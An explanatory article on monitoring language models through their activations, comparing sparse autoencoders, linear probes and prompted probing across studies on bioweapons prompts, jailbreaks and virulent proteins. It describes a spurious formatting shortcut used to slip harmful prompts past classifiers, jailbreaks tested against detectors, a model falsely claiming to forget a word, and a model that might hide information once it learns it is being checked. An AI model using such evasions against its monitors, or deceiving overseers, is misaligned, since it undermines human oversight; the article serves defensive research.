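# Using interpretability tools to monitor and defend AI models

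## How a model's internal activity can be read and used

Interpretability is AI research that looks for meaningful patterns in the numbers a neural network computes. Most of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, which take in text and predict what comes next. Their behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text rather than from handwritten rules, so developers can look up every number inside a model without knowing what most of them stand for.

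People who run AI models have practical reasons to read the models' internal activity. Some users ask for help with weapons or fraud, and some write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A model can also misbehave without being asked to, for instance by deceiving the person it works for. The usual defence is to have a second model or a human check the text that goes into and comes out of the model. Interpretability tools make it possible to check the model's internal activity while it runs. Since 2024, AI companies and academic groups have been testing whether this catches misuse and misbehaviour, and whether it does so better than simpler, cheaper methods.

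### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The paper came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and produced much of the work discussed below. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, and the layers between them process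 each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". To continue with "are" rather than "is", the model needs information about the plural subject at the last token, "table". Attention can copy that information from "keys". The vector at "table" must therefore differ from the one that "The key on the table" would produce.

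These internal numbers are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for every text, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. At each layer, the residual stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a model with 50 layers and a 5,000-number residual stream produces 250 million values in that stream alone. A monitor often uses only a single layer near the middle, which still leaves 5 million. A large part of the appeal of activations is that the model has to compute them anyway to produce its answer, so a monitor can get them with almost no extra computation.

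### Concepts as directions

A neuron is a single number in a layer, and most neurons don't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The idea that concepts lie along directions seems to hold up better. A direction is a fixed list of multipliers, one for each number in the activation vector, some of which can be negative. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction.

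Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that we should expect networks to represent concepts as directions, because nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying and adding. A neuron that matches a pattern by multiplying and adding responds more strongly the better the match, and adding its output to a vector moves the vector a certain distance in a certain direction. A later layer can then detect the concept in one step, whereas detecting a concept stored in a more tangled form would take several layers. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites exceptions from recent work, in which meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

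A vector of 5,000 numbers has room for only 5,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a model that can discuss enzymes, Icelandic politics and Python errors surely keeps track of more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents concepts with many more directions that are nearly perpendicular, which works because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

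Elhage and colleagues observed tiny networks storing more features than they had dimensions. Each network had to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

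Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and Levine calculates that if concepts 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading along direction 1 is 1.31, with the extra 0.31 coming from concept 2. Interference is much easier to limit in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A theorem from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, shows that if at most s out of m concepts are active at once, they can be recovered exactly from a vector whose length is some constant times s·log(m/s). For a million concepts with a hundred active, s·log(m/s) is about 920. The theorem assumes that the directions are already known, but in a trained network they first have to be found.

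### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network meant to recover that list from the activations alone. It rewrites an activation vector x as a few active units out of a very large number, then rebuilds the original vector from those few. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a standard version, which works as follows.

The encoder comes first. For each of its units, called latents, it takes the dot product of x with a learned vector eᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias), and replaces any negative result with zero:

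fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Most of the fᵢ come out as zero, and those that don't are the latents that "fire". The decoder then uses a second learned vector for each latent, dᵢ, which is the SAE's estimate of a concept's direction. It adds these up in proportion to how strongly each latent fired, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these vectors and constants so as to lower a loss with two parts:

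loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity. Multiplying each fᵢ by the length of dᵢ stops the SAE from lowering the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the direction vectors very long. Researchers choose λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a higher value leaves fewer latents active but loses information, while a lower value improves the reconstruction but makes the latents harder to interpret.

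Suppose an SAE has five latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both match the pentagon's five directions, with every bias at −0.31 and no constant vector. If concepts 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, the activation is (1.31, 0.95), and its dot products with the five directions are 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62 and −0.50. After adding the bias and zeroing negatives, the latents are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The decoder adds up directions 1 and 2 and recovers the activation exactly. If only concept 1 is active, the latents are 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the right latent fires but too weakly. A bias of zero would correct that value but let the neighbours' interference back in, so even in two dimensions the choice of bias is a compromise.

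The same pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. Its five directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 rebuild exactly the same activation as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Both descriptions have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the sparse one, whose strengths add up to 2 rather than 4.5.

Training an SAE requires many activations and the computing time to process them, but no labels for what each text is about. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small open models, with 73,728 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description of what it represents.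 Both this description and the assumption that the latent reflects how the model works are hypotheses.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions and tested four current sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on them. In the more realistic version, where some features are far rarer than others, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. On real activations, the researchers froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents are. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found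 the concepts the model works with.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another fault, "absorption", in which a general latent stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover because more specific latents have taken them over. For example, a latent for numerical quantities may stop firing on dates once a separate latent for dates exists. If someone relies on the label "numbers" and sets an alarm on the general latent, the alarm will then miss dates.

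### Linear probes

The plainer tool is older. A linear probe is a classifier that reads one property from the activations, and its whole formula is

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a learned direction of the same length, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on them, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. For a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, this means fitting 5,001 numbers, which is trivial compared with training an SAE. In the sentence about the keys, a probe for grammatical number would take the vector at "table" and return a high value if the subject is plural. Since the formula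 gives one score per token, a probe that judges a whole text also needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking their average or maximum.

The probe needs labeled examples, and its quality depends on the labels. Training finds whatever direction separates the two groups of examples, whether or not it relates to the property in question. If all the harmful examples are long and all the harmless ones are short, the probe may learn to detect length instead of harm. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and it can go unnoticed until the probe is used on a kind of text that was missing from its training data.

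Labels also let a probe reduce interference from a particular concept. In the pentagon, suppose that we want to detect concept 1 and that concept 2 usually interferes with it. The probe can tilt 18 degrees from direction 1, away from direction 2. This lowers the reading for concept 1 only from 1 to 0.95 and removes the interference from concept 2. An SAE can't adjust in this way, because it is trained to describe everything in the activations at once, without information about which concept someone will later want to detect.

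The two tools can be combined by giving a classifier SAE latents as input instead of raw activations. Researchers call this an SAE probe, and they call a classifier on the raw activations a dense probe. A person can read and check an SAE probe that uses only a handful of labelled latents, and restricting the probe to recognisable concepts might make it less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. However, the SAE discards some of the information in the activations before the classifier receives its input. Dense probes often performed better in head-to-head tests over the following years.

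### Monitoring, steering and auditing

People use these tools for quite different jobs, and evidence that a tool is good at one of them says little about the rest.

Monitoring means reading a property from a model's activations as it runs, so that a system or a person can respond. This requires only a correlation between the activations and the property. If a direction in the activations reliably tracks requests for help with weapons, an operator can act on it without knowing whether the model uses that direction. The correlation may not stay reliable, however, because attackers will look for prompts that break it.

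Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it does, usually by adding a vector to them or setting a latent to a chosen value. A direction that correlates with a property of the input does not necessarily affect the output. Levine distinguishes the direction that reveals a plural subject from the vector that makes "are" more likely than "is" when added. The two may be the same, but confirming that requires an experiment. The standard experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites part of an activation with its value from a different input and checks whether the output changes.

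An investigator auditing a model wants to know why it gave a certain answer, or whether it has a tendency that its developers have missed. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off the active latents one at a time to see which ones mattered for the answer "Sacramento". The five with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on that prompt, so it would have been easy to miss in a list ranked by activity. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how an SAE can give an investigator thousands of candidate explanations without anyone having to choose a concept in advance, as they must when building a probe.

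### The hopes of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, all of these uses were still plans. Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer block and 512 neurons, much smaller than any commercial model. The SAEs split the neurons' activity into thousands of features that were far easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would make it possible to monitor a network for a specific feature, change its behaviour in predictable ways, or show that it had used a given property of its input to produce a given output. It was not yet known whether any of this would work on a model that people actually used.

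In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents fired, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Among the live latents, one for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, though the SAE was trained only on text.

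People working on safety took notice of a set of latents for deception, secrecy, power-seeking, security vulnerabilities in code, hidden backdoors, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. Some of these latents affected the model's output as well as responding to its input. When the researchers forced the vulnerability latent to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug, where it would ordinarily have written the code correctly. In another trial, they asked the model to forget a word. The model replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this, and a latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they turned that latent up, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not really forget it.

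The researchers warned against assuming that the bioweapons latent would work as an alarm for misuse whenever it fires. They wrote that there is a difference between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The same distinction applies to weapons, because the passages that activate the latent include general discussion of why biological agents are dangerous, which a journalist or a student might type. The researchers also wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

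The researchers checked that when a latent fired strongly, its concept was present. An alarm depends most on the converse, that the latent fires reliably when the concept is present, but they found this much harder to measure and largely left it to future work. Coverage appeared patchy. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, and rare concepts were the most likely to lack one. They thought that extracting all the features in all the layers with these methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

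Templeton and colleagues made one limited comparison between SAEs and the simpler method, probing. Using the same few examples that had helped them locate a latent, they built a probe direction by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and steering with them mostly failed. This is evidence in favour of SAEs when examples are very scarce. The researchers left open whether this would be an advantage in practice, and a company that wants to detect a known kind of misuse can usually write or generate far more than a few examples.

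### Counting catches and false alarms

Detectors can be compared by their recall, which is the share of real cases they catch, and their false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. Every detector of this kind produces a score and flags whatever exceeds a threshold, so its owner can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but this also raises the false positive rate.

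A detector can have high recall and a low false positive rate and still be nearly useless by itself, because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 990 of the harmful requests but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags are right. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same detector would raise 990 correct flags and one false one, and would seem close to perfect.

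The false positive rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%, for even half the flags to be correct. The alternative is to accept that most flags are wrong and treat them as a shortlist. Engineers call this a cascade. A check that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes the flagged requests, here about 11,000 out of 10 million, to a slower check that uses more.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about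 0.83.

AUROC is convenient for ranking methods, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. A detector might score 1% of harmless requests above every harmful one, perhaps because those requests come from chemistry students, and rank everything else correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but on the service with 10 million requests, it couldn't catch any harmful ones without also raising about 100,000 false alarms.

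## Anthropic's 2024 test of sparse features on bioweapons questions

Templeton and colleagues found a latent for biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet but did not test whether it could detect misuse. Five months later, in October 2024, several of the same people reported a first attempt at detection in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, and compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Other groups have since repeated and disputed the results.

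A company can already train or instruct its model to refuse such requests. Bricken and colleagues hoped that adding a classifier on the model's internal activity would catch some of the requests these defences miss, because it would fail on different prompts.

Anthropic used two models, an 18-layer research transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, and took residual stream activations from the middle layer of each. It trained the SAEs on extra biology text so that the latents would cover biology in more detail. The main classifiers were linear probes, trained with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. For probes on the raw activations, the penalty used the squares of the weights, which shrinks all of them. The penalty for probes on the SAE latents used the absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a list of latents short enough to read.

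The training prompts were synthetic, generated for the study rather than collected from users. The test sets included held-out prompts of the same kind, several other synthetic sets and a set labelled "human". One synthetic set was a copy of another, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

### Max pooling

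A probe can classify a whole prompt using only the last token's vector. With max pooling, the SAE instead runs on every token, and the probe's input is each latent's highest value across the prompt.

Suppose one latent responds to dangerous pathogens, another responds to turning things into aerosols, and every prompt has 20 tokens. In a harmful prompt, the pathogen latent fires at 0.9 on one token and the aerosol latent fires at 0.8 on a different token. The pathogen latent also fires on four tokens of a harmless prompt from an epidemiology student, and the aerosol latent fires on four tokens of a harmless prompt about asthma inhalers. The table gives the pathogen value and then the aerosol value for each way of combining the tokens.

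| Prompt | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0, 0 | 0.045, 0.04 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Epidemiology | 0, 0 | 0.18, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Inhalers | 0, 0 | 0, 0.16 | 0, 0.8 |

A probe that adds the two maxima gets 1.7 for the harmful prompt and 0.9 and 0.8 for the others, so a threshold of 1.2 separates them. With averages, the harmful prompt gets the lowest total of the three, and no other choice of weights separates it from the others unless the probe also flags every prompt on which neither latent fires. In a real model, the last token is rarely this uninformative, because attention can carry information forward to it. But the model carries forward what helps it predict the next token, which may not include everything a monitor needs.

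Max pooling makes less sense for raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. For example, the strength of a concept might be the first number in a two-number vector minus the second. If a harmful prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the concept is strongly present on the first token. If a harmless prompt has activations (3, 3) and (0, 0), the concept is absent from both tokens. Taking the maximum of each number separately gives (3, 3) for both prompts, so no probe can distinguish the pooled vectors.

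A plain probe can avoid this problem by scoring each token and keeping the highest score, which would be 3 for the harmful prompt and 0 for the harmless one. How well this works seems to depend on the task. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that, for probes predicting harm from a model's reasoning, taking the highest score gave an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.72 for using the last token alone. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the highest score did worse than using the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10. Those probes had learned their directions only from last tokens, and those directions did not transfer well to other tokens.

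Using the maximum score can also easily cause false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes which rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when experts use sensitive biological or chemical terms for innocent reasons. He, Sel and colleagues instead average a probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens and then average the eight highest windows, so that a single alarming word can't determine the result. Together with a training penalty on isolated spikes, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

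### Results on the bioweapons prompts

With max pooling, the SAE probes did as well as the raw-activation probes on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the "human" set, however, the last token worked better than max pooling for the small model, and raw activations were slightly ahead of the latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues weren't sure why, but they suggested that max pooling might encourage overfitting to synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token does. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use the method, because real users' prompts presumably look more like the "human" set.

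The latents had their best result on the translated and encoded prompts, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe had 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated originals. In one example, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation probe changed its classification when the same question was written in text-message spelling, while the SAE probe classified both versions as harmless.

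Another experiment makes it harder to credit the SAE for these scores. Bricken and colleagues trained a probe on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild, and it did about as well as the others. They guessed that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a bit of each concept in that part, much as the weakly firing latent in the pentagon example left a remainder. If they are right, the SAE put some of the information about bioweapons into its latents but left a usable copy outside them, so it didn't isolate that information.

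Classifiers built on the latents were very easy to read. A decision tree classifies by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, and the simplest one needed only three latents, which responded to dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. Trees built on latents did better than trees built on raw activations, but both did worse than linear probes. Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable where performance matters most.

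### A fault in the training data

Among the latents that mattered most to the classifier, Anthropic's researchers often found one that had a large weight towards "harmless" but was unrelated to biology. It fired on instructions for formatting academic work, such as a word count or a request for italic headers. The latent was active in 10 to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of them were harmless, so the classifier had learned to treat formatting instructions as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

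Bricken and colleagues then used this spurious correlation to attack the classifiers. They wrote three endings that made the latent fire strongly, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words, and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. They also passed the raw-activation probe, which had learned the same shortcut, though no one could see it there. For comparison, the researchers looked for weak points using the raw activations with the largest weights and arrived at endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!" Most of the harmful prompts with those endings were still classified as harmful.

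Reading the latents exposed a fault that was hard to find with the other method Anthropic tried, although Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues later found faults in other datasets with plain probes too (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). The classifier still learned the shortcut, even though its inputs were readable. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports the same weakness in other classifiers for malicious prompts, where SAE features also picked up accidental patterns in the datasets.

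The shortcut also casts some doubt on the 0.96 result. The translated set was one of the three in which academic formatting correlated with harmlessness, and removing the latent lowered performance on that set. Some of the SAE probe's success in Korean and Hebrew may therefore come from recognising requests for italics.

### OpenAI's retest and prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on four tasks, using a version of GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models. For harassment and violence, they used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, with 522 held back for testing. For hallucination, they asked GPT-4o factual questions chosen to be hard for it, sampled five answers to each, and kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The probe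 had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the test set had 2,030 answers. The last task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with 1,706 reviews in the test set.

Their SAE had 512,000 latents, of which about 64 were active per token. Unlike Anthropic's, it had no extra training data related to the tasks. The probe used the 1,000 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For harassment, as few as ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful.

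Tillman and Mossing agreed with Bricken and colleagues that max-pooled SAE probes outperform probes on raw activations. The SAE probes' advantage depended on max pooling, which made the raw-activation probes worse, as the (3, 3) example suggests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had concluded the opposite about SAE probes a month earlier, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that most of the advantage from pooling disappears against attention probes, which learn which tokens to weigh. Tillman and Mossing compared their SAE probes only with simpler raw-activation probes, so their result doesn't settle that dispute.

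The exception was film reviews, where the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than probes on the last token when there was little training data. Tillman and Mossing think the model has already summed up the sentiment by the end of a review, so the earlier tokens mostly add noise. An SAE probe on the last token did better than the max-pooled one, which suggests that the pooling rather than the SAE caused the problem.

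They also tested a method called prompted probing, which takes more computing time when the monitor runs. The operator gives the model the passage, then asks it to answer yes or no to whether the passage contains, say, violence. The operator ignores the answer and uses a linear probe to read the activations at the last token, just before the model would reply. To answer the question, the model has had to gather its information about violence in the passage at that token. An ordinary probe on the last token can use only the information that the model happened to keep there for other purposes.

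Asking the model and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no" was a strong baseline that needed no training data. All the probes could beat it with enough labelled examples, and on hallucination they beat it by a wide margin. Prompted probing needed the fewest examples. Its lead over the ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were scarce, and the max-pooled SAE probe caught up with it given plenty of labels. Combining the two gave no substantial further improvement.

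Tillman and Mossing then tested harassment and violence probes on data unlike their training data. Some probes were trained on English passages and tested on other languages, while others had to generalize between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than ordinary last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat the ordinary ones in all four. The SAE probes did particularly badly when moving from English to other languages, which is close to the test on which Anthropic's SAE probe had done best. The two studies used different models, SAEs and tasks, any of which could explain the different results, but the benefit for foreign languages clearly isn't general.

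The choice therefore depends mostly on labels and computing time. An operator with no labels can ask the model directly. With some labels and computing time to spare, prompted probing is the best option. Checking many categories this way takes a manageable amount of compute because the model can process the passage once and then only the short question for each category. If the monitor has to run with almost no extra computing time, a max-pooled SAE probe is the better choice where someone has already trained an SAE, and a plain probe is better otherwise. Tillman and Mossing left out the option of fine-tuning a separate model. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matches or slightly exceeds their best results on harassment and violence.

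Another drawback of prompted probing is that the question reveals to the model that someone is checking for a particular kind of content. Probes that take less compute don't give this signal because they read only the original activations. A model disposed to protect its own unsafe output could respond to the question by hiding relevant information. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this in their results, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to do it.

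### Virulent proteins

In 2026, two researchers applied the same comparison to models that work with proteins instead of text. Their SAEBER study began as a 48-hour hackathon project, and Yu and Olson (2026) published a fuller version as *VFUSE*. They examined RFdiffusion3, which designs new proteins by gradually removing noise from a structure, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how a protein folds. Someone could misuse a design model to design new proteins around the active part of a toxin.

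Yu and Olson collected 275 virulent and benign proteins, with similar lengths in both groups. They slightly blurred each protein's known structure and had RFdiffusion3 restore it, which imitates what happens inside the model when it designs a similar protein. RoseTTAFold3 folded the sequences. Yu and Olson averaged the activations over the whole protein and trained linear probes on the raw values and on SAE latents. Related proteins often share both structure and function, so a probe can score well by memorising families. They therefore kept each family entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also ran RoseTTAFold3 on 1,200 sequences from a separate toxin dataset. The AUROCs were as follows, with "block" giving the layer's position in the model.

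| Model and block | Dataset | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, 6 | 275 proteins | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| RFdiffusion3, 8 | 275 proteins | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| RFdiffusion3, 12 | 275 proteins | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| RoseTTAFold3, 12 | 275 proteins | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| RoseTTAFold3, 16 | 275 proteins | 0.776 | 0.758 |
| RoseTTAFold3, 12 | 1,200 toxin-data sequences | 0.807 | 0.848 |
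| RoseTTAFold3, 16 | 1,200 toxin-data sequences | 0.803 | 0.820 |

The SAE probe's lead of 0.054 at block 12 of RFdiffusion3, which Yu and Olson emphasise, could easily be luck. It is the largest of seven differences, three of which favour the raw activations. Each figure is also an average over five test groups of only about 55 proteins each, and the SAE probe's score at that block ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 across the groups.

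*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) tested both probes and SAEs on a model of DNA at the same hackathon. A linear probe on raw activations detected antibiotic-resistance genes with an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe reached 0.977. The SAE latents were interpretable but less consistent than the probes.

Existing screens for dangerous proteins look for similarity to known ones or use classifiers trained on sequences. Yu and Olson compare their work with DTVF, a specialist classifier that Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) built on top of a protein language model. DTVF has an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.877 for the best SAE probe when related proteins may appear in both training and test sets. The two figures come from different datasets, and Yu and Olson say the comparison isn't fair. They also give 0.84 for another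 classifier, VF-Pred, which would put their probe ahead of it. But *DeepGVS* lists VF-Pred with an accuracy of 83.5% and an AUROC of 0.816, so the 0.84 may be an accuracy. It also lists accuracies of 84.6% for DTVF and 75% for BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences. DeepGVS, a newer specialist classifier, reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on another test set.

The latents also indicate which part of the protein caused it to be flagged. One latent fired most strongly on three positions within a single helix of a viper neurotoxin, and did so again when Yu and Olson repeated the run. The researchers also tried to steer RFdiffusion3 by adding a "hazard" direction while it redesigned ten dangerous proteins, but DTVF's scores for the results didn't change.

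## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests hidden by jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The team couldn't easily tell how good its SAEs were, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. It decided to test them on detecting harmful requests, including some hidden by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. This is a practical task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability, and simple methods for it already exist. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

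The team thought SAE probes might detect harmful requests in unfamiliar jailbreaks better than dense probes. A dense probe on the model they used, Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584 weights to adjust, so it can fit far more spurious correlations than a probe on a few latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, together with typical signs of a jailbreak, and that a good SAE would have one latent or a small cluster for each. A probe limited to a few latents would presumably use those, and they would mean the same thing in a new jailbreak as in an old one. The team expected dense probes to do at least as well on familiar prompts.

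### Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and still labeled them "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted rather than whether the model would refuse.

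The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful by keeping a prompt's wording but changing what the user asks the model to do with it. Some asked the model to count the words in the text. Others put the text in a numbered list of instructions and told the model to ignore that item. A detector that reacts only to alarming words wrongly flags all of these prompts.

The out-of-distribution test used different sources, different jailbreaks and different look-alikes:

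| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts, one machine-generated suffix | Another persona prompt, one prompt from a jailbreak collection |
| Look-alikes | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |
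| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

The probes read the residual stream at layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. Max pooling, which takes the maximum over all tokens, worked only slightly better than reading the single token that closes the user's message, though it had made a large difference in Anthropic's bioweapons study. Smith and colleagues suspect the gain was small because Gemma already gathers its information about harmfulness at the closing token.

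### Dense probes beat SAE probes

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. The team hadn't expected such a simple method to do so well on what seemed a complex task.

Probes on a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and failed to fit even the training set, although the best latent from an improved SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. The team then tried probes on 2 to 50 latents. Five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the probes fit the training set and did almost perfectly on the validation set. But they did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Choosing the latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts worked about as well as choosing them with a penalised regression.

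The team wondered whether the SAEs had been trained on the wrong text. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, without the model's replies. The team trained new SAEs on real chat exchanges and also fine-tuned the old ones on them. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

Another experiment checked whether the problem was the small number of latents. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, the vector it rebuilds from all its active latents. These probes have as many weights as a dense probe, so they are just as free to combine whatever they find. They still lost some AUROC compared with probes on the original activations:

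| SAE | Training | Validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

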